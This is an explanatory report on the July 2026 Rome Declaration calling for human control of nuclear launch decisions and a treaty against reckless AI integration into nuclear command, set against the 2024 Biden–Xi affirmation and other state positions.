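# The July 2026 Rome Declaration and state positions on human control of nuclear launch decisions

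## What does human control of a nuclear launch mean, and where can AI enter?

The Rome Declaration is titled "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons". Nobel laureates and other experts adopted it in July 2026 at an assembly hosted by the Vatican. They hold that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

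Governments had taken positions on human control before the Rome Declaration. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that decisions on nuclear use should stay under human control, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Nine states have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed that it does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

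Almost everyone in this debate favours "human control", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The differences become clear only when the term is applied to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems in the American NC3, on land, in the air and in space. Other states organise theirs differently, and India, for instance, reserves the decision to a political council under the prime minister. This section uses the American chain as its example because outsiders know it best.

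### From sensor to launch

The chain begins with American satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Ground radars can detect a long-range missile roughly ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*. Much of this early warning is already automated. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that follows fixed rules to recognise a launch, work out the trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. NORAD also has a newer tool, Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors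 into one picture. Machine learning could pick out faint or unusual patterns sooner than fixed rules do.

Then someone has to judge whether the attack is real. The American system raises an alert automatically when the data pass preset thresholds and two independent kinds of sensor agree, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Software calculates where and when each missile will land. An early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether a missile is real or a false alarm, Ideastream Public Media (2017) reported in an item featuring Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. AI might help the team tell warheads from decoys and discard false alarms, but it would have little data to learn from because real nuclear crises are few. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*,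 Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) list this shortage among the common worries about AI in these systems.

If the alarm appears genuine, increasingly senior officials join a conference call, and the president may be on it within minutes of the launch. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the strike options in the "black book", which planners keep up to date and lawyers have vetted. Command centres already use decision-support software, which filters data, assesses threats or proposes options without ordering a launch, to show leaders their options and the likely consequences. Saltini and her co-authors expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments and to re-rank targets continuously as intelligence arrives. At present, lawyers still review any new strike option that planners draft during a crisis, though hurriedly, and there is time to prepare only small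 strikes. Faster drafting would presumably shift the time pressure onto the lawyers.

The US president alone decides whether to launch. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, and automation plays no part in it. The European Leadership Network (2025), a London research group, finds that the five nuclear-weapon states seem to agree implicitly that people must make this decision, though they envisage AI supporting those people in several ways.

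For authentication, the president then reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", and officers at the Pentagon check it. The code proves the president's identity but does not itself unlock any weapon. AI has no announced role in this step, but Congress included a policy statement in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities.

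The Pentagon centre next turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which takes around a minute. Pre-programmed systems compose the message once a human has decided. Low-frequency transmitters and relay aircraft carry it to submarines. AI could find a path for the order through jammed or damaged networks. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers have said they want that help.

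People still turn keys at the end of the chain. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. They compare codes and enter the number of the strike plan, and their computers assign the targets. Two of the five crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused. The missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. AI enters execution mainly through targeting and guidance. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) lists the guidance of China's DF-26 missile among the uses of AI in nuclear-related systems, along with Chinese radars and early-warning platforms.

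It is hard to establish how far AI has entered NC3, partly because sources define "AI" differently. Mishra and Reiner apply the term to rule-based warning software that has existed for decades, while Mennesson and Harjani reserve it for systems trained on large datasets. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists (2025) workshop broadly agreed that AI is already present in parts of NC3, chiefly early warning and signal processing. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is also on its way into NC3, but they infer this from official hints and from the work that OpenAI and Anthropic do with American nuclear agencies and laboratories. That work is evidence of research and testing, not of a language model in the launch chain. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear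 weapons was "currently impractical", which is more a judgement about the technology than a promise to keep a human in that decision.

### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

Launch on warning is a posture that allows a state to fire its nuclear forces when it detects an attack, before the incoming weapons land. It exists because land-based missiles in silos sit at known locations, and a leader who waits may lose them. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", to stress that several independent sensors must confirm the warning. Su and colleagues call that label misleading, since the United States would still launch its missiles before any incoming weapon had exploded.

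A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the conference call, the transmission of the order and the launch itself all use part of this time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority. If radar confirmation takes ten minutes to arrive, a president in a hurry might decide without it.

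That estimate describes the worst case, a large surprise attack on American soil. It does not apply to a president who considers using nuclear weapons first, or to one who decides to absorb the attack and retaliate from submarines. Defenders of the posture argue that the president always has the option to wait, and that no president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Critics answer that the United States has received false warnings before, and that a leader who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Congress was concerned enough to require a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government.

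Other leaders may have less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, has put China's reaction time at "within a few minutes". Both figures come from individuals' remarks, not measurements, and Pakistan's government had an interest in dramatising the episode.

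AI could give a leader more time to decide on a launch by detecting an attack earlier and analysing it faster, but a state that fears a faster adversary might use that time to respond sooner instead. Su and colleagues found no direct link so far between AI and the build-up of launch-on-warning forces. However, launch on warning depends on early warning, and several nuclear-armed states have looked into using AI for it.

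### Three scopes of human control

The narrowest promise a government can make is that a person, not a machine, will make the final decision to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reads the existing statements by the United States, France, Britain and China as promises about the "ultimate decision". Under such a promise, software could still detect the attack, judge it genuine, draft the options and rank them, as long as the president picked one.

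A wider promise covers every action that informs or executes the decision. American policy since 2022 takes this form, but it covers only actions that are "critical" to informing or executing the decision, and the government judges which those are. Such a promise applies to both the warning officers in Colorado and the crews with the keys. It still allows automation. For example, the alert can be automatic if an officer checks it before it goes up the chain of command.

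The widest promise covers the whole NC3 system, the scope that Mennesson and Harjani find in resolution 80/23. It closes the gaps left by the word "critical", but it also includes software that matters little for control, such as programs that predict when a part will fail, which one presenter at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop classed as low-risk. Governments would also be expected to account for systems they hardly discuss in public.

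Specifying where in the chain a human must be leaves open what that human must be able to do. A person "in the loop" has to act before the machine proceeds, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. "Meaningful human control" requires more, including time, information and real freedom to decide otherwise, but it has no agreed legal definition. Governments have argued about such terms for more than ten years in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports growing support there for "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and continued disagreement over whether existing law already requires it. Russia objects to any talk of "meaningful" control. The gap is more basic for nuclear weapons because, as Su and colleagues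 point out, states have yet to specify which actions must be left to humans. An officer who approves whatever the screen shows, out of automation bias, would satisfy many of the formulas now in use.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of partly automated retaliation. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, traced it to the late 1970s, when Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a test on 13 November 1984, which American intelligence had tracked without understanding its purpose. Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead.

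Later accounts do not support the claim that Perimeter would launch "automatically". ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises the account of Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system. Officials switch it on in a crisis, and it then uses seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detects them, it tries to contact the political and military leaders, and if nobody answers, the condition for retaliation is met. People still had a role after that point. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* places them in a complex at Kosvinsky Kamen and says their superiors could authorise them in advance to launch.

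The system's existence and purpose are therefore well attested by a Western specialist and by people who worked inside the Soviet programme, but its present condition is not. The claim that Russia modernised it rests on the word of one retired general, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, published by Russian Defense Policy, translates the Interfax report of his statement.

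Perimeter is an awkward case for a promise that covers only the final decision. A human launches the missiles, but that person is a duty officer, not the national leader. The officer acts on the machine's report that nuclear weapons have exploded and that no one in Moscow is responding.

### What legal weight each kind of text carries

A private declaration, such as the one from Rome, does not bind any state. Its signatories speak only for themselves and can influence states only through persuasion.

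A joint statement by two leaders is normally a political commitment. Breaking it damages trust, but a successor can drop it without breaching any law. Such a statement can still be legally binding, because international courts consider whether a state meant to bind itself rather than what the document is called. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public announcements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. Governments that don't want to be legally bound therefore choose their verbs carefully.

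A General Assembly resolution on a matter like this is a recommendation under the UN Charter. Mennesson and Harjani stress that resolution 80/23 is not legally binding but creates some expectations about responsible conduct. They take the opposition of most nuclear-weapon states as a sign that those governments wanted to guard against such expectations. Repeated resolutions can also be evidence that states regard a rule as law. The International Court of Justice accepted this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but found that the resolutions before it fell short of showing this, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained.

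A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, and those states can usually withdraw. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans the weapons outright for its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

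## What does the Rome Declaration say, and who adopted it?

The Rome Declaration has a predecessor. In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago to agree on ways to prevent nuclear war. Two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, had started the project after the Mainau Declaration, a 2024 appeal, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Pugwash, an association of scientists that works on disarmament, hosted the Chicago meeting with two other bodies and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers. Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a veteran Vatican diplomat, contributed to the discussion there, according to Christian's *Cardinal Tomasi* (2025). Tomasi heads the Domus Communis Foundation, which organised the assembly in Italy a year later.

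Sources credit different groups with that second assembly. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) names Domus Communis, a Catholic foundation, as the main organiser. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups, says in *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) that it and the Chicago laureates initiated the assembly. Pugwash was an organising partner. These accounts are compatible if the disarmament groups proposed the meeting and Domus Communis ran it. That would also explain why a declaration about AI ends with its longest section, on abolishing nuclear weapons.

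### From Castel Gandolfo to City Hall

The participants met on 14 and 15 July 2026 at Borgo Laudato si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo outside Rome. On 16 July they moved to Rome's City Hall on the Capitoline Hill for the signing, according to a Vatican Media report that Independent Catholic News republished as *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. More than 200 people took part. They heard presentations on eight themes, including the use of AI in nuclear command, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) in the *Bulletin*.

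Working groups wrote the text. Maryann Cusimano Love, a political scientist, chaired one of them, according to Catholic University's *Professor Helps Draft Global Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) reports that another group, on "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", discussed AI regulation, international law and the prospects for talks among the United States, Russia and China. The groups worked partly from the organisers' preparatory papers. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) quotes a sentence from those papers about "an equally dangerous AI race", and the same sentence appears in the finished preamble.

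The organisers took their theme from *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, or formal teaching letter, on AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and the Vatican presented it to the public on 25 May. Clarke gives the signing date as the publication date. According to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo said at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed" and drew a parallel with nuclear disarmament. The first of the declaration's six principles, "Disarming the Next Arms Race", echoes his wording.

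The Pope's rule against entrusting decisions to artificial systems is broader than the assembly's. The encyclical, as quoted in *Rom*, Bartonitschek's report for the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, rules out entrusting them with lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions, which would include a drone choosing and killing its own target. The participants limited their rule in the Rome Declaration to the launch of nuclear weapons and did not mention autonomous weapons, although Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, had warned against them at the assembly. *Rom* is therefore wrong to say that the declaration contains the same rule as the encyclical.

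### One declaration, two titles

The Rome Declaration has appeared under several titles. Before it was finished, a Vatican News preview, reposted in the Diocese of Hallam's *World leaders, Nobel laureates, AI experts to gather at Borgo Laudato si'*, called it the "Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace". After the signing, Vatican Media used a much longer version of that title, which also mentioned autonomous weapons, "New Digital Protocols" and "Emerging Models of Digital Development". The finished document is titled "Humanity at the Threshold" and keeps the Pope's phrase in its subtitle, "Toward an Unarmed and Disarming Peace". Most likely the organisers had announced a working title, and some outlets kept using it after the drafters chose another. "Disarmed" and "unarmed" both translate the Italian *disarmata*.

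Two slightly different wordings of the declaration are online. One is on the *Bulletin*'s website, as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The other appears in *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, and on the British Pugwash website as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026). The *Bulletin*'s copy is probably the earlier version, because it misspells the name of the encyclical and the other two do not. Only the *Bulletin*'s copy includes a call for nuclear nations to "strengthen strategic stability", a phrase associated with nuclear deterrence, and campaigners for abolition may have welcomed its removal. The sentence on launch decisions differs only in word order. Quotations below follow The Elders' copy.

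### The nuclear clauses

In their third principle, the participants write, "An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon." This is the narrowest kind of promise about human control, but the term "automated system" is broad. It includes older rule-based systems as well as machine learning, so a government could not escape the rule by arguing that its launch system contains no AI. The rule also applies to both first strikes and retaliation. However, the participants don't define "final decision", and they use "should" where other clauses use "must".

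Their next sentence asks for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems for nuclear command, control and launch. They don't define "reckless", though the treaty's scope depends almost entirely on that word. A ban on only reckless integration would allow some integration, presumably including much of the warning and planning software that states already use. The only hint of a definition is the treaty's stated purpose, to maintain "meaningful human control". On that reading, integration is reckless when the person nominally in charge no longer has the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise.

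This doesn't resolve the difficulty, because that term has no agreed definition either. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* lists this problem as a recurrent theme of the meeting, since AI can also affect the information people base their decisions on. An officer with ample time and full authority can still be acting on false information.

The Rome Declaration also does not specify who would negotiate the treaty, which states would have to join or how compliance would be checked. Its list of systems includes command, control and launch but not communications or early warning, although the sixth principle uses the standard phrase "command, control, and communications". The omission may be accidental, but a government that wanted a narrow treaty could argue that it does not cover satellites and radars, the systems where automation has gone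 furthest.

The participants then demand that nuclear states carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The declaration asks for a narrower review, meant to make the forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". A false alarm caused by a faulty sensor rather than an intruder would not clearly be covered. The participants do not ask for outside inspectors or publication of the results, so a government could agree to a review without a treaty, a partner or the disclosure of secrets. But without inspectors or published results, other governments would have little way of knowing whether the review had been thorough.

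Two clauses deal with cyberattacks. Under the third principle, the participants want to prevent the malicious use of AI in cyber operations and attacks against "critical nuclear infrastructure", a term that might also include civilian power stations. Under the sixth, they ask states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The second request is more demanding for governments because it would rule out intrusions by their own intelligence services as well as by criminals. A state that plans to disable an enemy's missiles before launch has a reason to want access to these systems.

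Under nuclear disarmament, three principles after the launch rule, the participants call on states to take their forces off high alert, give leaders longer to decide and "move away from launch-on-warning and prompt-retaliatory postures". They do not specify how much longer or set a deadline. Yet these requests arguably do more for human control than the launch rule. A president with only minutes to judge a warning can satisfy that rule by approving whatever option the software ranks first. With hours, the president could question the software's assessment or call the other side. The participants acknowledge in the preamble that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement", but they do not make longer decision time part of the proposed treaty.

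Finally, they call for negotiations to abolish nuclear weapons permanently, with verification and "within an agreed and time-bound framework". They set no date, leaving states to agree on one. They want to strengthen the norms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In the meantime, they ask for a halt to the expansion of arsenals, new arms control talks and doctrines that reduce the likelihood of first use. The request on doctrines stops short of a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

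The people behind the assembly did not all give equal weight to the treaty on AI and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, said that the integration of AI into nuclear systems was well under way and could not be reversed, and concluded that the weapons had to be abolished. If she is right, a treaty on AI could at best limit further integration while the disarmament talks went on. A reader who thinks abolition is decades away might instead give the AI treaty priority.

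### The clauses on AI development

Much of the declaration concerns AI in general. The participants want developers to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and to be liable if the models depart from them. They oppose fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems, unless people can monitor and halt the process. They ask governments, companies and international organisations to enable a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI (the most capable models), with verification and outside evaluations. Other clauses promote benefit-sharing, the UN's scientific panel on AI, research on new international institutions, education for young people and a "digital commons" of data on existential threats. Part of this agenda gained industry support on 29 July, when more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to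 back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Clarke calls their request vague.

### What changed after Chicago

The 2025 text had a narrower subject and came from a smaller group. The University of Chicago says 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts wrote it, and counts 13 calls to action, while the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War counts 14 on its website. On AI, Clarke quotes a call for states to hold "increased cooperative dialogue" about the scientific, legal and military implications. A year later, the laureates wanted a treaty and had added demands on AI companies.

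They had also hardened their view of deterrence. The Chicago signatories conceded that fear of nuclear war had helped preserve some stability, though they called permanent dependence on it "a reckless gamble". The Rome participants make no such concession and reject the belief that lasting security can rest on fear. That position may be more acceptable to the Vatican than to a defence ministry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the Chicago proposals as "actionable and attainable steps" for world leaders. Both texts close with the same line from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Gross, who helped start the Chicago project, told the audience at City Hall that they had heard the suggestions before.

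### Who signed

Reports of the signing disagree. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) says that more than 200 academics, innovators and laureates signed. According to ANU, whose professor attended the ceremony, the signatories were the Nobel laureates present. A photo caption by Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin puts their number at "over a dozen". The document's heading mentions only adoption "by the participants". The reports fit together best if the whole assembly of more than 200 adopted the text and only the laureates signed it at City Hall. The published copies include no list of names that would settle the question.

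Three laureates are on record as signatories. ANU names Schmidt, and the Elders name Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege. Santos, a former president of Colombia, no longer holds an office that could commit the country. If all the laureates at the ceremony signed, Gross and the journalist Maria Ressa did too. The often-repeated figure of 30 laureates counts attendees, including organisations that have won the prize, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026).

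Other former leaders took part but were not reported as signatories. Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Commission, spoke about the rivalry between the United States and China, according to IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* reports that Catholic prelates were among those who adopted the text. Tomasi and Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the Pope's vicar for the diocese of Rome, spoke at the ceremony, but that does not mean they signed.

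Experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, and Bartonitschek includes representatives of technology companies among the roughly 200 people behind the declaration. None of these reports names an employee who signed or describes a company as endorsing the text. Their participation does not commit the companies to a slowdown or to legal liability for what their models do.

Reina said at the ceremony that the declaration obliges its signatories to prevent AI from authorising or activating nuclear weapons, according to Kathpress' *"Römische Friedenserklärung" zu KI und Atomwaffen unterzeichnet*. The published text contains no such pledge, and no signatory named so far commands any nuclear forces. In it, the participants adopt principles and ask others, mostly governments, to act on them. Members of the public can now sign it too, on the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's web page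 *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*, so a future count of signatures will not measure expert or official support.

### The Vatican and other governments

The declaration lists no states among its adopters, and none of the accounts of the assembly mentions an endorsement by a government. The preview of the meeting announced "representatives from 30 countries", which could mean national delegations. Ambassador Alexander Kmentt spoke on a panel about the ethics of AI and war. Rome's mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, welcomed the participants to City Hall, though mayors do not represent Italy in foreign policy.

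The Holy See is the hardest case because it is both the Catholic Church's central authority and a party to treaties. It lent its gardens as the venue, and the Pope's encyclical provided much of the declaration's language. Cusimano Love, who chaired a drafting group, also advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations and takes part in negotiations there. The Holy See is clearly sympathetic to the declaration, but hosting the event was not a formal endorsement, and the reports mention no diplomatic note or statement endorsing it. On abolition, the Holy See's legal position is already stronger than the declaration. IPPNW describes it as the first state to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is legally binding, unlike the declaration.

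Clarke's article of September 2026 mentions no reply from any of the nuclear-armed states. It covers only the first weeks after the signing, and a magazine article may miss a quiet diplomatic response. It is unclear whether any of them answered between then and December 2026. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and wrote that governments and international organisations would have to turn its principles into rules. Official silence would not be surprising, since the participants singled out no government, set no date for treaty talks and asked nobody for a formal answer.

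## What did the United States and China affirm in November 2024?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The subject took up one sentence of the readout. They met during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, shortly after Donald Trump won the American election and about two months before Biden left office. The presidents talked for 90 minutes, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and also covered Taiwan, trade, Ukraine, cyberattacks and many other subjects.

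The United States and China issued no joint text. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, or readout, and China in effect published two. The newsletter Pekingnology printed China's main readout next to the American one in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a fuller account on 17 November in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Xinhua, the state news agency, carried a third version the same day in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

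| Account | Nuclear weapons | Military AI | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| American readout (The White House) | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | Weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate |
| Main Chinese readout (Pekingnology) | "stressed the need to maintain human control" over the decision | No mention | Cooperate and promote "AI for good"; no mention of risks |
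| Chinese spokesperson (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision | Weigh the risks and take "a prudent and responsible attitude" | Deal with risks, make AI safer, cooperate |
| Chinese state news agency (Xinhua) | "stressed the need to maintain human control, instead of AI," over the decision | No mention | Cooperate and promote "AI for good" |

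The choice between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little, since Chinese officials used both within a day. Beijing left the sentence on military AI out of the text that most officials and newspapers would treat as authoritative, then let a spokesperson include it, so one cannot say that China rejected it. The spokesperson's paragraph on AI follows the American one almost clause by clause, which suggests that diplomats had settled the wording in advance. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also told reporters that the nuclear sentence "will be reflected in the readout" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

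Only Xinhua's version of the sentence mentions AI. The others appear in passages about AI, but their wording, taken literally, also rules out giving the decision to an older rule-based machine.

### What the sentence covers

The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not rule out using software for warning, decision support or execution. Neither government specified who must make the decision, so a duty officer with authority delegated in advance might qualify, as in the Soviet Perimeter system. They also did not specify how much time or information "control" requires.

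The presidents provided no means of verification either. They did not agree on definitions, set up a body to take the matter further, or offer to describe their command systems to each other. They did endorse existing military and diplomatic channels, but as a way to manage the relationship in general.

Even the verb "affirm" is cautious, because affirming "the need" for something only states a shared opinion. Neither president promised to do or refrain from doing anything. There were two separate texts and no signature, so it would be hard to argue that they meant to bind their countries legally. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, cites the declaration as an example of a mutual understanding that fell short of a formal agreement.

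The Lima wording permits AI to be part of a launch decision, for example as a program that ranks the president's strike options. Many summaries make the statement sound more restrictive. Dawn's headline, *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), could apply to the whole chain of command. *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, describes a statement on keeping AI out of launch decisions.

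### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That round produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry.

Both governments nevertheless gave the Geneva talks some credit in Lima. The White House introduced its passage on AI with the phrase "building on a candid and constructive dialogue", and the Chinese spokesperson used nearly the same phrase. Both also mentioned that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. These statements are standard diplomatic courtesy and don't establish that the delegates in Geneva negotiated or even discussed the nuclear sentence.

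Before the Lima meeting, China had resisted committing to human control over nuclear weapons. Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, officials from nearly 100 countries attended a summit on military AI in Seoul, which produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" calling for human control over nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, as AFP reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). About 60 countries backed the document, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, which adds that the White House had already disclosed that China had earlier refused to make a commitment on the subject.

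Two months after Seoul, Xi accepted a sentence on human control. The official accounts of the Lima meeting do not explain the change, but the two texts differ in scope. The Seoul blueprint called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, which would include warning and execution as well as the decision. The Lima sentence covers only the decision. China may have objected to the scope of the Seoul text rather than the principle of human control. It may also have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington, in the hope of getting something in return. Timing could also have mattered, because Xi used the meeting to express readiness to work with Biden's successor.

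### A first step, or one that cost nothing?

Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. In the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project, he also presents it as proof that rivals can still manage risk together. The United States already had a broader policy, but *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024) reports that China had never said this before.

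Chatham House makes the best case for the affirmation, arguing that it eased fears that the major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions and showed that they could agree on something in this field. The second benefit is easier to defend, because nobody outside China can check how its command system works. Xi, unlike Biden, was staying in office, so China's half of the affirmation did not depend on an election.

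Sceptics can argue that the affirmation did not require either government to change anything. There was no public sign that either leader planned to hand the decision to a machine, and leaders rarely want to give up such power. A government secretly building an automated system would also have good reason to affirm human control, so the affirmation is weak evidence of its plans.

This objection is stronger for the United States than for China. Chinese officials withheld the sentence for months, which suggests that it had some value to Beijing, perhaps only as a bargaining chip. The affirmation also gave other governments a statement to quote, and the UN General Assembly cited it a year later in resolution 80/23. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists it among the encouraging signs, even though the American institute warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

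### Its standing under Trump

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in South Korea that October. The White House's account of the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), focuses on trade and fentanyl.

Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chatham House suggested that the two leaders could reaffirm the Lima commitment and perhaps go further. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) mentions nuclear issues only in relation to Iran and North Korea, and does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports Trump's statement that the leaders had discussed nuclear arms control, and notes that Chinese statements did not confirm the American claims about Iran and North Korea. One government's account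 of these meetings is therefore weak evidence of what the other accepted.

The Beijing summit revived the talks on AI. The leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University. Teams from the two countries held talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva. It was the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described it in July.

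At the Washington summit the leaders formally established the dialogue, whose stated purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese kept "AI"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both names. The American passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not mention nuclear launch decisions. China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). This could help in a false alarm, whether or not AI caused it.

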